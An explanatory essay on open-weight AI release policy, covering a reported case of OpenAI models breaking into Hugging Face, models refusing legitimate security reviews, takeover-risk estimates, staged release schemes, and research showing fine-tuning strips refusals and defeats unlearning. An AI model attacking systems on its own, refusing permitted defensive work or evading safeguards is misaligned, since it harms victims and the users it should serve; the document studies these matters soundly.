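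Some coverage has exaggerated the story. The headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with helping to stop the attack. But Hugging Face credits it with the forensic analysis, lists the repairs separately, and doesn't name the model that raised the original alarm. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

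The case shows that refusals can hurt the people they are supposed to protect when those people most need help. It gives less support to the claim that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attacker's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, and that it was roughly level on narrow cyber tasks with Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and an even stronger unreleased OpenAI model. GLM-5.2 was good enough to work out what the attackers had done despite being several months behind them, though it might not have been good enough to find the vulnerabilities beforehand.

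### Vetted access

Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack logs without refusing. Published weights are one way to get such a model, but a company can also lift the refusals on a closed model for customers it has checked. OpenAI did this soon after the attack by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

In June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), a group of security chiefs, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the Trump administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models, arguing that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. They made the same argument as the July letter, but for access to closed models whose weights no one was proposing to publish.

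Experts drew different lessons from the July refusals. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, said the refusals were opening the market to competitors but thought American companies should control who gets which capabilities rather than simply remove the safeguards.

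Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as revised in October, is one such arrangement. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individual researchers and open-source maintainers as well as organisations. Applicants need a paid plan and must prove their identity. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Two days is a long time for someone under attack, so the programme mainly helps those who enrolled before they needed it. Following Hugging Face's advice also takes preparation, because defenders need to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work, and it generally requires participants to let it retain their data. A company that can't send stolen credentials to an outsider therefore still has a reason to want its own copy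 of a model.

Vetted access would therefore provide much of the benefit in the Hugging Face case without open release. But open release still lets users run a model privately in-house, and it serves people who would never get through the vetting or never think to apply.

### Defenders outside the programmes

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online course company Coursera, had a similar experience with a much more ordinary job. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), he describes asking AI models to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, a free program for running AI assistants that he had just released with a colleague. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol completed the review. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol had mapped out the likely lines of attack quite well before it refused to go further. Ng's team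 finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Ng saw no security benefit in stopping people from finding flaws in their own code. This is persuasive in his case, although a model can't easily tell whether code belongs to the person asking. He doesn't say what flaws the open models found, so his story is better evidence of the obstruction than of how well those models worked as substitutes.

In an earlier letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Ng had used the Hugging Face case to accuse some closed developers of stoking fear to get their competitors regulated. He also compared models to hammers, as Nous Research does. But he thinks models should refuse requests for detailed directions to hurt people or for help with clearly criminal acts. Anyone who objects to the refusals a developer trains into an open-weight model can remove them.

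Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database software Redis, wrote in July 2026 that open-source maintainers outside the AI companies' cyber programmes can't find as many bugs as they otherwise could, while "people with the right interests" can get access to frontier models or retrain open ones for attack. These maintainers are often unpaid, but much of the world's software depends on their code, so their lack of access also affects the people who use that software.

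His example also supports the case against release, because retraining open-weight models is one of the methods he says attackers use. Anthropic's programme now admits maintainers who apply as individuals, which answers part of his complaint, but that doesn't help a maintainer who has never heard of the programme or doesn't want to show a private company a passport.

Sanfilippo thinks AI could cause human extinction, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing something new. He argues that developers usually publish weights only after testing, and after similar closed models have been on sale for some time. A secret model is only a few terabytes of data, which one disloyal employee could leak. He wants an international safety body, recognised by governments, to judge whether models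 are safe. He also points out that people would die if slowing AI down delayed medical discoveries.

If he is right, laboratories need better security and outside supervision. That doesn't make publishing a dangerous model safe, because a leak would be bad for the same reason as a deliberate release. His lower estimate of the risk from open models also depends on when he made it. He wrote that open models couldn't yet pose the biological danger, and that developers could leave the relevant science out of their training when that changed.

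The people with most to lose from cyberattacks may not be able to use a powerful model even if they have it. Delangue has claimed that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Hugging Face had security engineers, spare computing power and long experience of running models. Most hospitals have none of these, so its success is weak evidence that they could do the same.

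Platformer thinks publishing an open model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos could plausibly help hackers more than defenders, because nobody can suspend an attacker's access to an open model.

### Accepting deaths now to lower a later risk

Ng and the signers of the July letter think release makes people safer from the attacks that worry its critics. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, conceded much more to the critics. In 2025 he estimated that publishing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year, but concluded that it would probably still do more good than harm.

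The 100,000 figure is an average over possible futures. In most of them nobody dies, and in a few a pandemic kills millions. Greenblatt based his estimate on COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He guessed that releasing such models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A tenth of a percent of 30 million is 30,000, so his total requires an increase nearer 0.3%, or some pandemics much worse than COVID.

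Greenblatt says the estimate is quite uncertain and depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are even slightly competent. One reader objected that terrorists already ignore many cheap ways to do enormous damage. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists lowers the risk substantially, but he feared that a few well-publicised attacks could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

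Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than selling access to the same model would. He doubted that it could, so he thought releasing such a model would be a mistake if judged by the kind of economic benefits that most of the July letter discusses.

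Greenblatt reached the opposite conclusion because of a much larger danger. He put the chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected perhaps 20% of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. He thought open weights would reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the big companies retrain the models and study their internal workings, which helps them learn how to keep later systems under control. He thought open weights would also reduce it by letting the public see sooner what AI can do.

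A rough calculation, which Greenblatt did not make, shows why he thinks this outweighs so many deaths. Twenty percent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people. If open weights cut that expected toll by one part in 16,000, they would save as many people as AI-aided bioterrorism would kill in a year.

The calculation is just as sensitive to a small increase in the danger. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights also help outsiders build more capable AI, which he thought was probably bad. If the overall effect were to raise the danger by one part in 16,000, release would cause twice as many deaths as the bioweapons alone. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights make takeover more or less likely. Greenblatt said he hadn't fully justified his own judgement.

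Another reader disputed the research benefit, saying that safety researchers had barely used the large models DeepSeek published and worked mostly with small ones. Developers could keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk by publishing only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones and whose training data is cheaper to filter. Greenblatt himself wrote that the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

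His practical advice was much more cautious than his arithmetic would suggest. He called release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and said he wouldn't campaign for it. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He wanted developers, at the least, to remove virology from the training data and to call for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. But he advised people who are mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against these releases.

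Greenblatt thought open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less sure about models that could greatly accelerate bioweapons research, but expected that releasing those would be harmful too. The first of these limits looks closer than it did in 2025. By August 2026, Willison had reported that Claude was producing 80% of Anthropic's code, and that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had designed a chip to run a small AI model. Neither fact measures the speed of AI research, but anyone relying on Greenblatt's argument now has to check whether his conditions still hold.

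### Waiting for a warning

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would also let releases go ahead for now, but his reasons are mostly political. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people hate preparing for disasters and see anyone who demands sacrifices beforehand as a tyrant. Once a disaster happens, they love reacting to it, often too strongly, and think anyone who urges restraint is weak. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock", a small disaster that comes before a large one, would be too late.

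He thinks AI takeover meets that condition because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Crime with open-weight models doesn't meet it, in his view, because governments would step in. If criminals use the models to break into companies, the damage may run to billions of dollars, but he expects governments to panic and ban the models rather than let the internet collapse.

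Alexander makes the same argument about biology, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. At the first stage, someone mailing anthrax might kill two people instead of one. He expects that to be enough to get open weights banned.

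He doubts, however, that open weights can last, and says he would be shocked if defenders using open models prevented even a small disaster. But he sees little downside to letting them try, and thinks the freedom open weights offer makes the attempt worthwhile.

Alexander raises the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack between the twofold improvement and the thousandfold one, in which case the first warning would be the catastrophe. He considers this a real risk but an unlikely one, because AI should make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. Even if it doesn't, he expects the hacking alone to alarm people enough.

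That last reply works only if a hacking scare leads to a broad ban, because rules that covered only cyberattacks would not reduce the biological danger. Even a broad ban would stop only later releases. If people have already downloaded a model capable of the thousandfold improvement when the first two victims die, a panicked government will be too late to get it back.

Alexander cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of people reacting once something has happened, but their reactions differed. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, although *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill was drafted before news of the attack. Platformer found people on social media dismissing the attack as a marketing stunt. More than 270 organisations signed a letter that treats AI-driven attacks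 as a reason to spread open models more widely. The break-in was a precursor of sorts to a larger disaster, and people mostly took it as proof of what they already believed. However, closed models did the hacking, so it did not test how governments would respond to a disaster caused by an open one.

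## The case for holding weights back until conditions are met

Most people who want developers to withhold dangerous weights would accept publication later, once the model or the world has changed enough. They disagree about how much change is enough and who should judge it. Few of them say what should happen to a model that never becomes safe to publish.

### The 2023 argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the first full argument for this position in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, when GPT-4 was the leading model and Meta had just released Llama 2. A foundation model is a general-purpose model such as GPT-4, and by "open-source" they meant only that anyone could download the weights. They expected developers would have to keep some very capable models closed, "at least initially", because releasing them would be too dangerous. They did not claim that any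 existing model was that dangerous, and they agreed that openness had so far been good for most software and most AI.

They expected stronger models to break this pattern. When programmers publish ordinary software, the people who find and fix its flaws usually gain more than the people who exploit them. An AI model's flaws take longer to study and often have no simple fix, and attackers can switch off its safeguards. Anyone could remove the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code.

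Publishing one model can also make others easier to attack. Researchers used two open-weight models to produce strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were secret.

Seger and her colleagues wanted developers to ask what they hoped to achieve by publishing, and whether a safer method would achieve it. For example, a model that discovers drugs might also discover poisons. A trusted laboratory could run it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone without releasing the model.

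They also objected to treating open release as democratic. Publishing weights gives programmers more say over what they build, but it gives the public little say in how companies use AI, and a private company usually makes the decision to publish. They suggested citizens' assemblies, or giving a body that represents the public a "golden share" that could outvote all the other shares in a company. These ideas answer part of Howard's worry about concentrated power, but not his objection to needing permission, because somebody would still control access to the model.

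They wrote "at least initially" because they expected that a withheld model might become safe to publish as society grew more resilient and safety methods improved. They didn't say how to tell when this had happened, and they left the detailed standards for release to later work by industry bodies and open-source communities.

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei is now the best-known sceptic about publishing the most capable models. In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he said his second-greatest worry was the misuse of AI. His greatest was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He wrote that open weights have little to do with that worry, and that the most dangerous model might be one a company trained in secret for the Chinese army.

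He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, but he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which some officials were reportedly considering. Such a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping the terrorists and criminals he worries about, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

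He would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through safety tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended). Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

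Amodei agreed with much of the July letter, but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely", and gave biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, using materials that are easy to buy. He wrote that defending against it would take years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

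He wants rigorous testing to settle such questions, though it can settle only some of them. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice through the steps of growing a virus, but they can't learn from testing it how quickly a country could produce a vaccine or how many people would try to make a weapon. Those facts also determine whether publishing the model would do more harm than good.

The July statement also doesn't say what should happen when a model fails. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters, so it would have to retrain the model, keep it closed or publish it anyway. Amodei mentions modular training as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. If retraining didn't work and the rules forbade publication, that model would be banned. This would fit his position, since he says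 only that he opposes banning open-weight models "as a category".

A global testing system would also take time to set up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Until these institutions act, developers have to decide for themselves what to do with a model that has failed its tests.

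### Lessig and Brockman

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, has similar worries, although he founded Creative Commons, which writes licences that let people share their work freely, and sat on the boards of two leading organisations for software and internet freedom. In an interview given when Llama 3 was Meta's current open model, he compared releasing open weights to giving away a bomb with no sure way to defuse it, according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*.

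Lessig still supported open software, but he thought it made no sense to extend the argument for it to every technology. He pointed out that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear bombs. The comparison shows that spreading a capability doesn't always make people safer, but it doesn't show that AI is such a case, because language models have many peaceful uses and nuclear bombs have almost none. Lessig also said that the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that open models might be the only way for developing countries to get access to AI.

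He said he would worry less if chips had switches that could shut down a dangerous model, users couldn't remove safeguards, and researchers better understood how to control AI. None of these conditions had been met when he spoke. The switches would also conflict with the ownership argument, because someone else would control a switch in the user's computer.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more specific warning in August 2026, a month after his company's models broke into Hugging Face. He wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the break-in gave a glimpse of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. OpenAI had been giving its strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders since earlier in the year, but other companies had published weights with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the best. Another such model was due at the end of August, and Brockman thought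 it would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name the model, but his link led to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* pointed out.

Brockman said defenders had to find and fix their flaws before attackers did, but he did not ask Z.AI to keep the weights closed. He tried his own advice on his website, a simple static site. In about 15 minutes GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems, including settings that let other people forge email from him, and it fixed them over the next hour. He expects AI may eventually give defenders a lasting advantage, because models can learn to write more secure code and to prove mathematically that a program is secure. His case for holding back capabilities is therefore that it gives defenders a head start.

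He also admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its own models. Tests used to decide on release can therefore understate a model's capabilities, even when a leading developer has full access to the model and every reason to measure it well. OpenAI could respond by tightening its safety requirements, but that would have come too late if it had already published the models' weights.

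### Who profits from closed weights

Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed models, so free ones that are nearly as good threaten their business. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good. The next month, critics accused Anthropic of trying to shield its business from open competitors, which Amodei denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

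OpenAI has similar interests. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and The Next Web put the valuation it was defending to investors at $852 billion. A week before Brockman's warning, the company expanded its own programme for approved defenders (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Brockman recommended applying for it, though he said competitors also had good tools. Vetting defenders may well be a sensible precaution, and it also brings in customers.

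Mandatory testing could favour these companies even if the rules treated everyone alike. Large developers can afford the tests more easily. A closed developer whose model fails also has more ways to pass a retest, because it can add filters and monitoring that would be useless on a downloaded model. This advantage reflects a real difference in risk, but it also helps closed developers commercially.

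These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims about danger against outside evidence, but they don't explain the whole position. Seger and her colleagues, who worked mostly at universities and research institutes, reached much the same conclusion three years earlier. Lessig was representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers when he gave his warning.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting is valuable because publishing a model's weights is permanent. If developers could undo a release, it would often be sensible to publish the model, watch what happened and withdraw it at the first sign of serious trouble. Since they can't, they need to find out before release about anything that might change their minds.

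Suppose, as an invented example, that people would lose 6 units of benefit by waiting six months for the model, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. If the developer publishes today, the release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the expected harm is 20 units.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm and has a 2% chance of happening if the developer publishes the weights now. Suppose also that waiting would lose 6 units of benefit. If waiting cuts the chance to 1%, it prevents 10 units of expected harm and is worth it. If waiting cuts the chance only to 1.5%, it prevents 5 units, so the developer should publish now. Waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance by more than 0.6 percentage points, so the size of the catastrophe alone doesn't justify the delay.

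Waiting can reduce the expected harm in two ways. People can use the time to repair software or stock up on vaccines, and the developer can learn more about the model. Suppose the 2% chance of catastrophe reflects a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous and would lead to catastrophe 20% of the time, and a nine-in-ten chance that it is harmless. If six months of tests would show which kind it was, and the developer would never release a dangerous model, waiting would remove all 20 units of expected harm. The developer would give up the model's later benefits only if it turned out to be dangerous. The tests would not reduce the expected harm if the developer would release the model whatever the results.

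Further waiting can also stop being worthwhile while a model is still dangerous. Suppose the first six months cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, but another six months would cut it only to 0.8%. The second delay would prevent 2 units of expected harm but lose 6 units of benefit, so it isn't worth it. The developer must then choose between publishing now, with an expected harm of 10 units, and never publishing. If the model will be out of date in six months, publishing offers only 6 units of benefit, so the developer should keep it closed. If it will stay useful for two years, publishing offers 24 units, so the developer should publish it despite the risk.

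Nobody has real numbers to put into such a calculation. The closest thing to a trial came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. Z.AI then published GLM-5.3, nearly five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The vulnerability count comes from Anthropic's own researchers and covers only discovery. Each flaw still needed a fix, which the organisations running the software then had to install.

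The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that the head start had prevented a disaster. In early October he wrote that if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have sped up an existing trend. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed.

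"Black October" then brought a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes software companies would have to make.

The mild first month of GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about the danger in April, because defenders had already spent months looking for flaws with Mythos. Anyone would expect a quiet September if the head start worked, but Lambert would expect the same if the danger had been small all along. The 10,000 flaws show that defenders used the time, but not how much harm they prevented.

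### A fixed head start

The AI researcher Richard Ngo would like open models to stay a year or two behind the best closed models, so that people have time to prepare for each new danger. He still has a strong presumption in favour of open models, which he credits with much of the progress in understanding how AI systems work inside. When he wrote, he thought open models were already that far behind, so he saw no need for new rules.

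If open models caught up, however, Ngo would require a waiting period before anyone published the weights. During that time defenders could use the model, perhaps through the developer's servers, and build it into their defences. He likens this to computer security, where people who discover a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they announce the flaw. Brockman estimates that open models are only a few months behind in cyber capability, so Ngo's condition may now hold, at least for hacking.

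Ngo wants the period to have a fixed length because he fears that red tape and special interests would otherwise drag it out. Z.AI's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a short, voluntary version of such a period, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their strongest cyber models, with no planned end, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A deadline doesn't account for a model that never becomes safe, because the developer may publish it when the time is up, whatever anyone has learned. That may be acceptable for software flaws, which people can repair in a known and fairly short time. It is much harder to accept for biology, where six months would be of little use against a weapon that takes years to defend against. Ngo himself worries that attackers will outpace defenders in the long run, since people can strengthen their infrastructure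 but can't do much to upgrade the human body.

### Proof before a block

Dries Buytaert would make publication the default and require a government to justify stopping it, but in *Responsibility follows control* he calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, publishing it could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

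More than a decade ago, Buytaert wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee software. He now prefers the way governments regulate cars. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. With cars, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar may be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Buytaert would similarly give duties to the people who train models, distribute them, build products with them and use them.

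He would let a government block a release only if those measures could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government would also need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He would judge the first point by comparing the model with closed models and other existing tools, and the second by whether people could get the same thing from another country or website.

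A closed model that can design an attack but refuses to do so for most users gives those users much less help than an open-weight model with the same ability and no working safeguards.

Under this test, a government could not block a model's release merely because the model had never been shown to be safe. It would need evidence that the model would clearly make mass murder easier and that people could not readily get an equivalent elsewhere. Buytaert doesn't say how long a block should last or what would lift it.

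Clear evidence is a hard standard to meet for rare disasters. In the invented example above, a 2% chance of catastrophe was enough to justify a delay, yet few officials could produce clear evidence of a 2% chance. Buytaert has reason to set a high standard, because he is deciding when a state may overrule a developer and fears rules that only the largest companies could satisfy. A developer deciding about its own model can delay release on weaker evidence without forcing anyone else to delay.

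### Stages without a fixed end

Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes some of its own weights, would widen access to a model in steps. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* starts from two questions: is the model safe, and is the world ready for it? The first covers what harmful tasks the model can do, how easily people can use it, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. The second covers how well organisations can repair their systems, catch attacks and develop new defences. A model could therefore fail this year and pass later because defences have improved, without any change to its weights.

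At each step the company would choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports. Defenders might first use the model through the company's servers. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it there, for example to build tools that repair software, and vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company could cut off access only until it released the weights.

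It sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, which it thinks provides most of the benefits of openness. That may be true for a business adapting a model to its own work, but it would not help Gladstein's dissident, whose requests would still pass through a company's servers.

Thinking Machines credits open weights with showing how shallow trained refusals are, and cites the research on character strings that Seger and her colleagues had listed as a danger. Both descriptions are right, since the work gave attackers a method and gave developers a reason to stop relying on refusals. The research stage, by giving researchers controlled access, might still provide that benefit to developers while helping attackers less.

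The company has applied part of this framework to two models it published, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested them for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking ability, and more common kinds of misuse. They also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. One, Apollo Research, looked for signs that the model would scheme or sabotage its users' work.

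Staff then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These were the most relevant tests for an open-weight release because they showed what the models could do once someone had removed their refusals. The altered versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

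Inkling was a fairly easy case, however, because neither model was among the most capable and people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in the dangerous areas. The company addressed whether the world was ready by noting that defenders were already dealing with models at that level. That shows Inkling would not make their job much harder, but it does not show that they were coping. The assessment is therefore weak evidence of what Thinking Machines would do with a model that was clearly more dangerous than anything available.

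The company says the stages in its framework need not end with published weights, and that a model it withholds today may become less risky as defences improve. But it hasn't said what evidence would justify each step or what should halt the process, and promises to publish these "stop conditions" later. Without them, a company eager to publish could decide that the evidence was good enough, and outsiders would have no agreed standard to hold it to.

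### Tiers, and models beyond them

Özcan and colleagues would give developers less discretion. Public AI safety institutes would help set the risk thresholds and the tests, and a model's results would determine how openly its developer could release it. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download its weights. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they could experiment without getting a copy.

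Özcan and her colleagues want common standards because companies now reach very different decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, with few constraints. The comparison shows that one developer's caution did not set a standard for another. It doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous because, as Özcan's team acknowledges, general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

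Even experts would find it difficult to agree on thresholds. Özcan and her colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that making such a weapon still took considerable expertise, but they studied different kinds of AI, and RAND was much more alarmed. A regulator might keep monitoring the risk after reading the National Academies report but act at once after reading RAND's.

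The vetted downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. Özcan and her colleagues model them on databases of genetic and health information, such as the UK Biobank, which give access only to approved researchers. But one careless or disloyal researcher could leak the weights and make a restricted model open. Seger and her colleagues recount that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and that the weights leaked onto the internet within about a week. A sandbox is safer for a truly dangerous model because researchers never have a copy of the weights.

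Özcan and her colleagues give the clearest answer about a model that never passes: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." They ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They think withholding such models may turn out to be the safest course, especially if governments, safety institutes and technical experts agree, though better ways of tracing models might later allow some releases. Howard's objection is strongest here, because the developer, and any government that could command it, would still have the models that everyone else lacked.

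## Whether dangerous capabilities can be removed before release

If developers could remove a model's dangerous capabilities before release, waiting periods, tiers and stages would be unnecessary. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have tried to make trained models forget dangerous knowledge, but anyone who has the weights can soon undo both safeguards. Keeping dangerous texts out of the training data works much better, at least for biology and in small models.

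### How long refusals last

Estimates of how many models people have stripped of their safeguards depend on how they are counted. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper used a simple keyword search to estimate that there were about 7,000 on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on the site. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on home computers.

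Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other people's copies remain, in other formats and on other sites. People produced about 89 altered originals a month until a new program automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

These figures are a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve honest or dishonest purposes.

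Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of fine-tuning it withstands. Each step shifts the model's weights slightly, based on a small batch of examples. Casper says the best defences that developers add after pretraining usually withstand a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at most.

The inventors of these defences often report much better results, in the thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the gap to the lack of a common test, so they built one. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. They also varied the settings of each attack, as a patient attacker would.

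All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack. After that attack, each scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 means complete and convincing compliance with harmful requests, and lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. The second result matters because a model that complies with every request but is no longer capable enough to help poses little threat.

A defence may withstand the attacks its inventor tried but fail against slightly different ones, and someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying attacks until one works.

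### Making a finished model forget

If unlearning really removed a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, stripping its refusals would do no harm.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to one subject while leaving its response to others alone. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The treated model was at first extremely bad at predicting medical text, but its ability came back almost at once when they fine-tuned it on medical papers. Their largest treated model needed about a thirteenth as much text to recover this ability as a model trained without the medical material needed to learn it.

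Other teams have had similar results with other unlearning methods, which suggests that these methods mostly block access to knowledge that is still in the weights. Casper, who works on the problem, says it is "hard to overstate" how limited progress has been, although he expects better methods soon.

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability during final testing can therefore only train the model to refuse related requests or to unlearn the ability, and anyone who downloads the weights can undo both.

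### Deep Ignorance

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of identical design from scratch, some on the full set of texts and others on a filtered one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

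The filter used a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. In the main stage of training, both the strong and weak versions removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents. In a shorter final stage, the strong version applied the same rule, while the weak version passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

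The team then asked the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | Guessing | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
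|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk, all options visible | 25% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biological risk, answers judged separately | 25% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 25% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

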